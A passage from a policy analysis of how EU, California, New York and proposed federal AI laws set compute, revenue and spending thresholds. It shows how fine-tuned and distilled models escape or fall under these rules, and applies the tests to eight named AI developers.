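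The EU guidelines also leave a gap just below 10^25 operations. When a developer starts from existing weights, the guidelines add the compute used to train those weights to the new model's total. Suppose a company takes an open model trained with 8×10^24 operations and adds 2.5×10^24. The modified model's total is 1.05×10^25, above the EU's threshold. But the company added less than a third of the original model's compute, so it probably doesn't count as the modified model's provider, and the original provider's model is still below the threshold. Apparently nobody owes the strict duties unless the Commission decides that the change was significant.

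### How synthetic data counts in Europe

Synthetic data is training data generated by a model. Under the guidelines, a developer must count the operations used to generate synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, including any examples it discarded. A developer that generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10 must count the operations used to generate all 100. It doesn't have to count those used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because it may be unable to tell that data apart from other public material.

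For a distilled model, the developer must count the compute the teacher model used to answer questions, but doesn't have to count the compute used to train the teacher, which is nearly always much larger.

Generating a teacher model's answers usually adds little to the compute total. A teacher with 200 billion active parameters uses about 4×10^11 operations per token. If a firm collected 13 million private answers of 2,000 tokens each, generating them would add about 10^22 operations, or a thousandth of the EU's threshold. Counting this compute matters more for a developer that generates trillions of tokens and discards most of them.

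The Commission's requirement to count compute used to generate synthetic data may be hard to comply with. The Commission accepts estimates that the provider believes are within 30 percent of the true figure, but a firm that buys answers from another company's service often doesn't know the size of the model behind it, so it can't easily work out how many operations each answer took. The American definitions avoid this difficulty by not mentioning synthetic data, so developers can argue that generating it isn't training.

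### Whose compute counts under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act counts both "the original training run" and later training that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". California's SB 53 uses almost the same words, and Cooley notes that New York's 2026 amendment copied California's definition nearly verbatim.

If one company does all the training, using 9×10^25 operations for the first run and 2×10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1×10^26 and the model is clearly a frontier model. The rule is much less clear when a second company does the later training, because neither law specifies whose original run counts.

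On a wide reading, the original model's compute counts toward the threshold for the second company. The threshold is based on the compute used to train a model, and if that included 2×10^26 operations, it still does after someone else fine-tunes the model. The phrase "preceding foundation model" doesn't require the earlier model to be the developer's own. Fine-tuning is also a form of training, so a company that fine-tunes a frontier model could be said to have trained one.

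The wide reading would stop companies from avoiding the threshold by splitting a training run. Suppose one company trains a model with 9×10^25 operations and sells the weights to another, which adds 2×10^25. If each counts only its own work, neither is a frontier developer, even though the finished model is above the threshold. The rule on affiliates wouldn't necessarily help, because it combines the revenue of companies under common control (and, in the federal bill, their spending) but not their compute.

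On a narrow reading, a company counts only the training it carried out itself. The words "the developer applies" suggest that legislators had one developer in mind throughout. The purpose of the laws also supports this reading, since SB 53 directs the California Department of Technology to keep the term "frontier developer" for companies that are themselves at the frontier.

The wide reading also has consequences that are hard to accept. Under it, a retailer with $2 billion in sales that spends $300 fine-tuning an open frontier model to answer delivery questions would become a large frontier developer in California. It would have to publish a safety framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A university laboratory that did the same fine-tuning for an experiment would also be a frontier developer. New York exempts academic research at accredited colleges in the state, but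 Cooley points out that California has no comparable exemption.

Legislators probably intended the narrow reading, at least for small changes. SB 53 leaves a court some room for compromise, because the phrase "other material modifications" suggests that trivial fine-tuning shouldn't count. A court could then count the original run against a second company that does substantial further training, but not against the retailer.

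The FRONTIER Act makes that compromise harder. It uses "substantial modification" where California uses "material modifications", and elsewhere defines the term as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights. That definition makes little sense in a rule about counting compute, since releasing weights takes no training. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days after enactment to write criteria for such modifications and could use them to settle the question.

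Law firms have mostly advised caution. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether they are covered. Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53* tells companies to list every foundation model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified and to estimate the cumulative compute. Neither firm says which reading is correct. A startup can easily make the list but may have no way to learn how much compute the original developer used.

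The disagreement mostly concerns fine-tuning. Distilling a frontier model into a separate student doesn't modify the frontier model, so even the wide reading wouldn't add the teacher's compute. If the student began as another developer's open model, the wide reading would add the compute used to develop that model, which may be far less than the teacher's.

### New York's deleted clause

New York came closest to covering distilled models directly. The New York State Senate text that passed in June 2025 counted a model as a frontier model if it was distilled from one at a compute cost of more than $5 million. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) compares this clause with SB 53, which defines a frontier developer by the 10^26 threshold and has no separate clause for distillation.

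An earlier draft from the New York State Senate set no minimum cost in the clause on distilled models, so any model distilled from a frontier model would have counted. The draft instead used the $5 million figure to define a large developer. Moving the figure to the distillation clause exempted distilled models that cost less than that from the duties, even when a large developer made them.

The duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, which also protected small firms. A startup that distilled other companies' models would have had to train about twenty students, at just over $5 million each, before the duties applied. The distillation clause therefore mattered mainly for the large laboratories' own smaller models. If a laboratory spent $8 million distilling its flagship into a cheaper product, the student needed a safety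 protocol before release. Under the amended law, the same student is exempt unless its own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

New York's definition of distillation would also have missed much of the distillation that developers do. It covered only "supervised learning", in which a student model copies examples, and only students that were smaller than the teacher and had similar abilities. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. That probably isn't supervised learning, so New York's clause might not have covered it, even though a student trained this way learns from the teacher's judgments.

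A student model that copied one valuable skill might also have fallen outside the clause because its overall abilities weren't similar to the teacher's. A model distilled from another student might have fallen outside it too, since the clause required the teacher to qualify by its own training. The $5 million figure covered only the final training run, so it probably excluded the cost of buying or generating the training examples.

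The 2026 amendment deleted the clause along with the rest of the cost tests. The clause would have applied to few firms, so deleting it removed little protection against independent distillers. It removed more protection against the laboratories' own small models, which many customers use.

### One firm under each rule

A hypothetical firm with revenue of $20 million distils a teacher model that another developer trained with 2×10^26 operations. The firm uses a total of 10^24 operations, most of them to train a student model that starts with new weights. At Heim and Koessler's price, the 10^24 operations cost $700,000. The table compares this case with one in which the teacher's weights are open and the firm spends the same number of operations fine-tuning them.

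| Law or bill | Distilling into a new student | Fine-tuning the original's weights |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | No duties | No duties, because the work is below 3×10^25 operations and $10 million |
| New York, June 2025 | No duties, because the student cost less than $5 million and the firm isn't a large developer | No duties, because the firm hasn't spent $100 million |
| SB 53 and New York, as amended | No duties | None on the narrow reading; a basic report and incident reports on the wide one |
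| FRONTIER Act | No duties | The same as in the states, but with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Ordinary duties for a general-purpose model | Probably no provider duties, because the firm added less than a third |

Only the EU's law covers the distilled student model. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 operations to train, so the firm has the same duties as every provider of such a model, though a free and open-source licence would exempt it from the technical documentation. The firm would have to test for dangerous abilities only if the Commission classified the student as a model with systemic risk on grounds other than training compute, such as its test results.

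The European outcome is backwards if the aim is to manage severe risk. A firm that fine-tunes the original model directly gets a model at least roughly as capable as the teacher and probably takes on no duties, while a firm that distills a weaker student becomes a provider. This is because the ordinary duties mostly concern documentation and copyright, and a new model needs its own documents, but a lightly modified one can rely on the original's.

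The firm could spend much more without changing the American results. To pass New York's old $5 million line, it would have to use about seven times as much compute, and it would still need more than $100 million in total spending. To pass 10^26 operations, it would have to use a hundred times as much compute as it does now. No one could tell from the firm's spending or revenue whether the student model was nearly as good as its teacher.

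### Ways to cover derivative models

The most direct solution is to count the original model's compute toward any model derived from it. The firm's student model would then count as 2.01×10^26 operations and exceed every compute threshold, but so would a class project distilled from the same teacher. A teacher's compute is often secret, and outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of two. Counting all of it would also treat a weak student model as if it had all the teacher's abilities. And almost every new model learns from some AI-written text on the internet, so legislators would need a rule for how much of that text makes a model a derivative. The Commission's decision to leave out public synthetic data shows how quickly counting such text becomes impractical.

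A separate cost threshold is simpler and exempts class projects. It works reasonably well for heavy modifications, because a company that spends $10 million training an open frontier model further may well produce something significantly stronger, and it can afford to test the result. But distillation can be so cheap that a threshold low enough to cover DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student model would also cover thousands of academics and hobbyists.

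Capability tests would distinguish harmless distilled models from dangerous ones, whatever each cost to train. They would also be a heavy burden, because a serious set of tests for biological or cyber risks costs far more than $300 of fine-tuning. A law could require tests only for derivatives that the developer releases publicly, or have a government institute test a few of the most popular ones. Government testing would cost small firms almost nothing, but it would happen after release and need staff that regulators have trouble finding.

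Legislators could instead put the duty on original developers. These companies are few, have money and staff, and know their models best. Before releasing weights, they can fine-tune a copy for harmful tasks and test how well it performs them. New York's 2025 text required large developers to describe how they would test whether a model could be modified, or used to create another frontier model, in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. *Beyond Training* cites research by Williams and colleagues that supports starting with voluntary guidance and duties on original developers before regulating the firms that build on their models.

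Even a careful original developer can't recall open weights, and if Anthropic's account is right, distillers can collect millions of answers before anyone stops them. Strict duties could also discourage companies from releasing the open models that small firms use, as Engine argued about SB 1047.

All four approaches could therefore reach many small firms and academics, directly or through the models they use. For most derivative models, duties on the original developer would reach these groups the least. An EU-style power to designate individual models, which the FRONTIER Act lacks, would cover the rare distilled model that turned out to be dangerous.

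Relying on the original developer to check a model works only if the law requires it to. In California, a frontier developer with revenue of $400 million can release the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations without a safety framework or any tests for dangerous abilities. On the narrow reading, the firms that fine-tune the model have no duties, so nobody has to check what it or its derivatives can do.

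## Eight developers measured against each test

Most of the developers in the earlier examples were hypothetical. Applying the tests to eight real ones shows how much the results differ, and how little outsiders know about the companies that the tests would exempt. OpenAI, xAI, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI are American, Mistral is French, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are Chinese.

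### What outsiders know about each company

In the table, "stated" marks a company's own figure, and "estimated" marks an outside estimate or a calculation from the company's figures. "Unknown" means the figure is secret or no reliable current estimate exists.

| Developer | Largest training run, in operations | Annual revenue | Money raised | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6.4×10^25 for GPT-4.5 (estimated); later models unknown | Billions of dollars (stated) | $122 billion in early 2026 (stated) | Its foundation and investors |
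| xAI | About 5×10^26 for Grok 4 (estimated) | Its own unknown; its parent's is billions of dollars (stated) | $6 billion in May 2024, and more since (stated) | SpaceX |
| Mistral | 2×10^25 to 4×10^25 for Mistral Large 4 (estimated) | Unknown | €3 billion in September 2026 (stated) | Founders and investors |
| Safe Superintelligence | Unknown | Unknown, probably very little | $1 billion in September 2024, and more since (stated) | Founders and investors |
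| Thinking Machines Lab | Unknown | Unknown | $2 billion in July 2025 (stated) | Founders and investors |
| Reflection AI | Unknown | Unknown | Total unknown | Founders and investors, including Nvidia |
| DeepSeek | 3.3×10^24 for V3 (estimated); later models unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng |
| Moonshot AI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Founders and investors |

The best-documented training run belongs to xAI. Epoch AI calls Grok 4 the largest known run.

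Whether OpenAI meets the compute threshold is less certain than its size suggests. In mid-2025, Epoch AI rated its estimate for GPT-4.5 as low-precision and gave no figure for GPT-4.1, o1 or o3. None of its estimates at that time put an OpenAI model above 10^26 operations. But Epoch AI also finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If OpenAI kept that pace after releasing GPT-4.5 in February 2025, its largest training run passed 10^26 operations by the middle of that year.

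Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how much computing power five leading developers use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The estimates don't cover the other six developers in the table. Almost any size test would cover these five companies, so the new estimates do little to show whether a smaller laboratory has crossed a threshold.

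### How each company fares under five tests

The next table applies five tests: the EU's presumption, California's upper-tier test, the training-cost test that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, the FRONTIER Act's large-tier test and the test in Anthropic's framework. For the FRONTIER Act, it uses the July 2026 figures. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Representative Trahan published an outline of a revised bill on 19 November but not its full text.

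| Developer | EU | California | New York, 2025 version | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Almost certainly | Almost certainly | Almost certainly | Yes | Proof that no model has passed 10^26 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly | Almost certainly | Nothing plausible |
| Mistral | Almost certainly | No | No | No | Probably not | A run above 10^26, or $1 billion a year on research |
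| Safe Superintelligence | Unknown | Very unlikely | Unknown | Unlikely | Unknown | Its largest run and its yearly research budget |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Unknown | Unlikely | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | The same, and whether it has earned $50 million in three years |
| Reflection AI | Unknown | Unlikely | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | The same |
| DeepSeek | Not on V3's figures | Not on V3's figures | Not on V3's figures | Not on V3's figures | Not on V3's figures | A run 3 times V3's for the EU, or 30 times for California |
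| Moonshot AI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Its largest run, then its revenue |

New York's old $100 million test, like SB 1047's cost floor, corresponded to about 1.4×10^26 operations in 2024. If chip prices have fallen as Heim and Koessler expected, it now corresponds to about 3.3×10^26. Grok 4 exceeds both figures. A laboratory that trained its first large model in late 2026 would have to use well over 10^26 operations before the old test applied.

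By the usual formula, Moonshot would reach 10^25 operations if it trained a mixture-of-experts model with 50 billion active parameters on 33 trillion tokens, an amount within reach of a well-equipped developer. It would need 333 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. A Chinese developer that builds sparse models could therefore enter the EU's strict tier long before the American laws applied to it, unless it used an enormous amount of computing for reinforcement learning.

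The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes Anthropic's test as covering Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and "potentially Meta". That matches the table, but the list could grow quickly because a developer can meet the test with one year of high sales or one large research budget.

### Well-funded laboratories with little to sell

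Critics of the June federal draft had Safe Superintelligence in mind when they objected to a revenue floor. The company raised $1 billion in its first announced round. At Heim and Koessler's price, chips for a training run of 10^26 operations would have cost 7 percent of that. Only the company can say whether it has done such a run, and most of the entries in its row depend on the answer.

If the developer's largest run used 4×10^26 operations, the 2025 version of New York's law would have imposed the full set of duties on it, while California's law and the FRONTIER Act would put it in their lowest tiers.

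Anthropic's test might not cover Safe Superintelligence either. The Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) sets a spending threshold of $1 billion a year. To exceed it, Safe Superintelligence would have had to spend its whole first funding round within a year, and Thinking Machines Lab would have had to spend half of its $2 billion.

Anthropic's earlier proposal, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, might have covered more of these developers. It suggested thresholds of about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion a year in research or capital expenditures. The 2026 framework raises the revenue figure fivefold and no longer mentions capital expenditures. A laboratory that spent $1.2 billion on chips and $200 million on researchers in a year would have met the older test. It would meet the newer one only if chips count as research spending, which the framework doesn't specify.

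The EU's law has a different gap. A laboratory that keeps its model for its own research may not count as a provider, and so may have no duties under the law, even if training the model took far more than 10^25 operations. The American definitions handle this case better because they apply from the start of training.

Cesar Fernandez, who handles state and local government relations for Anthropic, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a startup reaching $500 million in revenue. WIRED wrote that a handful of promising startups arguably could, because a competitive frontier model now takes billions of dollars in capital. But capital isn't revenue. Fernandez meant to reassure small companies, and his remark also implies that a startup could raise billions of dollars and stay exempt because its revenue is under $500 million.

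Reflection AI is hard to classify even though it releases its work. According to StartupCafe's *Startup-ul francez Mistral lansează un nou model de inteligenţă artificială*, the company presented its first open model in early October 2026 and claimed that it performed about as well as GLM 5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. That comparison doesn't show how much compute Reflection used, so outsiders can't tell from it whether California's lower tier applies.

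### Mistral, above one compute line and below the other

Mistral disclosed enough about its newest model for a rough estimate. StartupCafe reports that the company trained Mistral Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, for two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell processors. Each can perform about 2.5×10^15 operations a second at the precision that developers traditionally use for training. At 40 percent of full speed, which is a reasonable rate for a large run:

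4,000 × (2.5×10^15) × 0.4 × (5.2×10^6 seconds) ≈ 2.1×10^25 operations

Lower-precision arithmetic could double the total to about 4×10^25. If the count of 4,000 refers to units that hold two processors each, the total could double again to about 8×10^25. Every version of the estimate is above the EU's threshold and below the American one.

Mistral therefore falls outside the state laws regardless of its revenue. Under Anthropic's framework, it exceeds the compute threshold and is exempt only because its revenue and spending are below the size test's limits.

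That could change soon. Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* announces that the company raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. At $1.15 to the euro, Anthropic's test would cover Mistral if it spent 29 percent of that money on research in one year. The chips for a run of 10^26 operations would cost at most about 2 percent of the €3 billion. Such a run would take five to ten months on the cluster that trained Large 4.

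A company's training compute doesn't always rise with each new model. Epoch AI estimated that Mistral Large 2, from 2024, took 2.1×10^25 operations, about the same as the lower figure for Large 4. Mistral Large 3 may have taken less than either. According to NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, it has 41 billion active parameters out of 675 billion, and Mistral trained it on 3,000 H200 chips. By the usual formula, it would pass 10^25 operations only after training on 41 trillion tokens. Those chips, again at 40 percent of full speed, would take a little over three months to reach that total.

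The summary of training content that the EU requires doesn't settle such cases, because developers report the amount of text only in three broad bands. Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports the top band, "more than 10 trillion tokens", for Ministral 3, a model with 8 billion parameters. That implies a minimum of about 4.8×10^23 operations but no maximum. The summary is more useful for tracing derivative models, since Mistral lists its earlier Mistral Small 3.1 as a model on which Ministral 3 depends.

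### When the owner's revenue counts

SpaceX owns xAI, so the California statute that Counsel Stack reproduces treats SpaceX as an affiliate and counts its revenue together with xAI's. SpaceX's revenue from launches and satellite internet is many times $500 million a year, and xAI's training runs exceed 10^26 operations, so xAI is in the upper tier regardless of what Grok earns. If xAI is now a division of SpaceX and not a separate company, SpaceX itself is the developer and the result is the same.

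Anthropic's framework counts only revenue derived from AI, so revenue from rockets is excluded, and its scope provisions don't mention affiliates. The framework almost certainly covers xAI anyway because of xAI's research spending. But a group with a smaller AI programme could take advantage of the missing affiliate rule by dividing its AI sales between two subsidiaries with $300 million each. Anthropic would need to add such a rule to prevent this.

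California's affiliate rule could also matter for DeepSeek. Liang Wenfeng founded both the company and High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that paid for its early work. If he controls both, California would add the fund's revenue to DeepSeek's. High trading income at the fund could then move DeepSeek into the upper tier even though it gives its models away, provided that it had also trained a model above 10^26 operations. To apply the rule, California officials would need the accounts of the fund, which is private.

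Nvidia's revenue would count toward Reflection AI's only if its investment gave it control of Reflection. But if Nvidia or another large company bought Reflection outright, Reflection could move into the upper tier without any change to its models. The statute is unclear on whether the buyer's revenue from before the purchase would count immediately or only from the following year.

### Chinese developers and American law

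Many American companies download a Chinese open model and run it on their own machines, or pay an American hosting company to run it for them. According to StartupCafe, the most advanced open models have come mostly from China, and their use in other countries has grown quickly.

The American definitions are broad enough to include foreign developers. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act applies to any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that trains a large enough model, and a foundation model counts if anyone makes it available or uses it in such commerce. DeepSeek could therefore be covered without an American office if it completed a much larger training run than V3's.

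Enforcing the duties would be much harder. California's Attorney General could sue a Chinese laboratory in the upper tier and would probably win by default if the laboratory didn't appear. The state would then hold a judgment for perhaps $1 million against a company with no bank account or staff in the United States. Courts generally refuse to collect penalties for a foreign government, and a Chinese court would have little reason to make an exception. A developer that wanted American customers or investors might comply to protect its reputation, but one that only publishes weights would have less reason to.

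Officials could pressure the American companies that host the models, but the state laws don't require a host to obtain a safety framework from the developer or to stop offering a model that lacks one. Even an order that stopped every American host wouldn't remove the copies people had already downloaded.

The EU has a little more leverage. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative there before it puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they present systemic risk. The form for training-content summaries has a space for the representative's name, which Mistral, as a European company, marks as not applicable. A Chinese provider above 10^25 operations would have to fill it in, which would give the Commission a contact in Europe, though it could still struggle to collect a fine.

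Washington has relied mainly on restricting chips. Lau and colleagues report that on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. The rule may slow Chinese laboratories, but it imposes no safety duties on them. If it works, it will also tend to keep their training runs below 10^26 operations, where the American safety laws don't apply.

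Anthropic's framework addresses foreign developers mostly through duties on domestic ones. Anthropic wants covered companies to watch for unauthorised distillation of their models and to have channels for reporting it to the government and each other. The second half of the framework aims to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out, "wherever the capability originates". That is a sensible response to models that American law can't control, although Anthropic admits that the most useful measures will take years to build.

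Weak enforcement abroad also affects domestic competition. If Reflection AI trained an open model above 10^26 operations, it would have to file at least basic reports and incident notices, while a Chinese rival with a similar model could ignore those requirements. The reports cost little to produce, so the disadvantage would be small. It would grow if legislators required every frontier developer to commission audits, which is one argument for keeping the lowest tier's duties light.

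### How far behind the exempt developers are

The case for exempting a developer is much stronger if its models are years behind the best ones, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that since January 2026 the most capable open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by only about four months on Epoch's index of general capability. The average gap was 8 points, which is comparable to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 and slightly wider than in October 2025.

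In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks and warned against generalising from that result. The warning matters because the duties target a few dangerous abilities, and open developers may be further behind in some than in others.

Neither estimate measures exempt developers as a group. Some open models come from large companies with enough revenue to owe the upper-tier duties if they trained above 10^26 operations. The estimates also leave out closed laboratories that have released nothing. They describe the best open models, and some developers here are further behind the frontier. StartupCafe reports that Mistral acknowledges Large 4 is behind the most advanced systems in some areas, including programming.

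Even so, a four-month lag is short compared with the delays in the laws. An open developer whose revenue passes $500 million in March has nine or ten months before California's upper-tier duties begin. If its lag is average, it could reach and then pass the frontier's March level in that time without publishing a framework.

The lag also measures how long a closed model's safeguards can delay misuse. Boursorama's *IA : Mistral tente de revenir dans la course avec son nouveau modèle* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have models so powerful that they restrict the public versions for safety reasons. If an open model matches one of these a few months later, its users can remove any restrictions it has. Mistral sees this openness as an advantage, arguing that companies and governments shouldn't depend on a closed supplier that could switch off the abilities they use to defend against cyberattacks.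 Open models help both defenders and attackers, and a developer can test which group a model is likely to help more before it publishes the weights.

### What the exempt developers publish about safety

Mistral has made the clearest commitments. Europe Alternatives' *Mistral AI*, a directory entry, lists it as having signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Under the code, a developer of a model with systemic risk is expected to write a safety framework and a report on the model. Signing was voluntary, but the underlying duties are mandatory for Mistral because its largest models are above 10^25 operations. Its safety work is therefore better evidence of what European law requires than of what an exempt company would do voluntarily.

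Mistral made Large 4 available on its own platform on 6 October 2026 and planned to publish the weights on 27 October. According to Boursorama, Mistral intended to use the three weeks to study the model's abilities and behaviour with developers, cybersecurity specialists and public authorities. It is right to do this before publishing the weights, since Mistral can't recall them afterwards. But three weeks is a short time to find and fix a serious problem, and a fixed publication date makes it harder to respond to one.

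DeepSeek's reports on V3 and R1 describe in detail how it trained the models and how they scored on mathematics and science. This detail doesn't replace a safety framework, but it lets outsiders calculate V3's compute, which they can't do for OpenAI's recent models.

Less public information is available about Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab, Reflection AI and Moonshot. They may test their models carefully in private, but a customer or an official can't tell a laboratory with a strict internal policy from one without. The state laws would not require any of the four to disclose whether it has such a policy unless it entered the upper tier.
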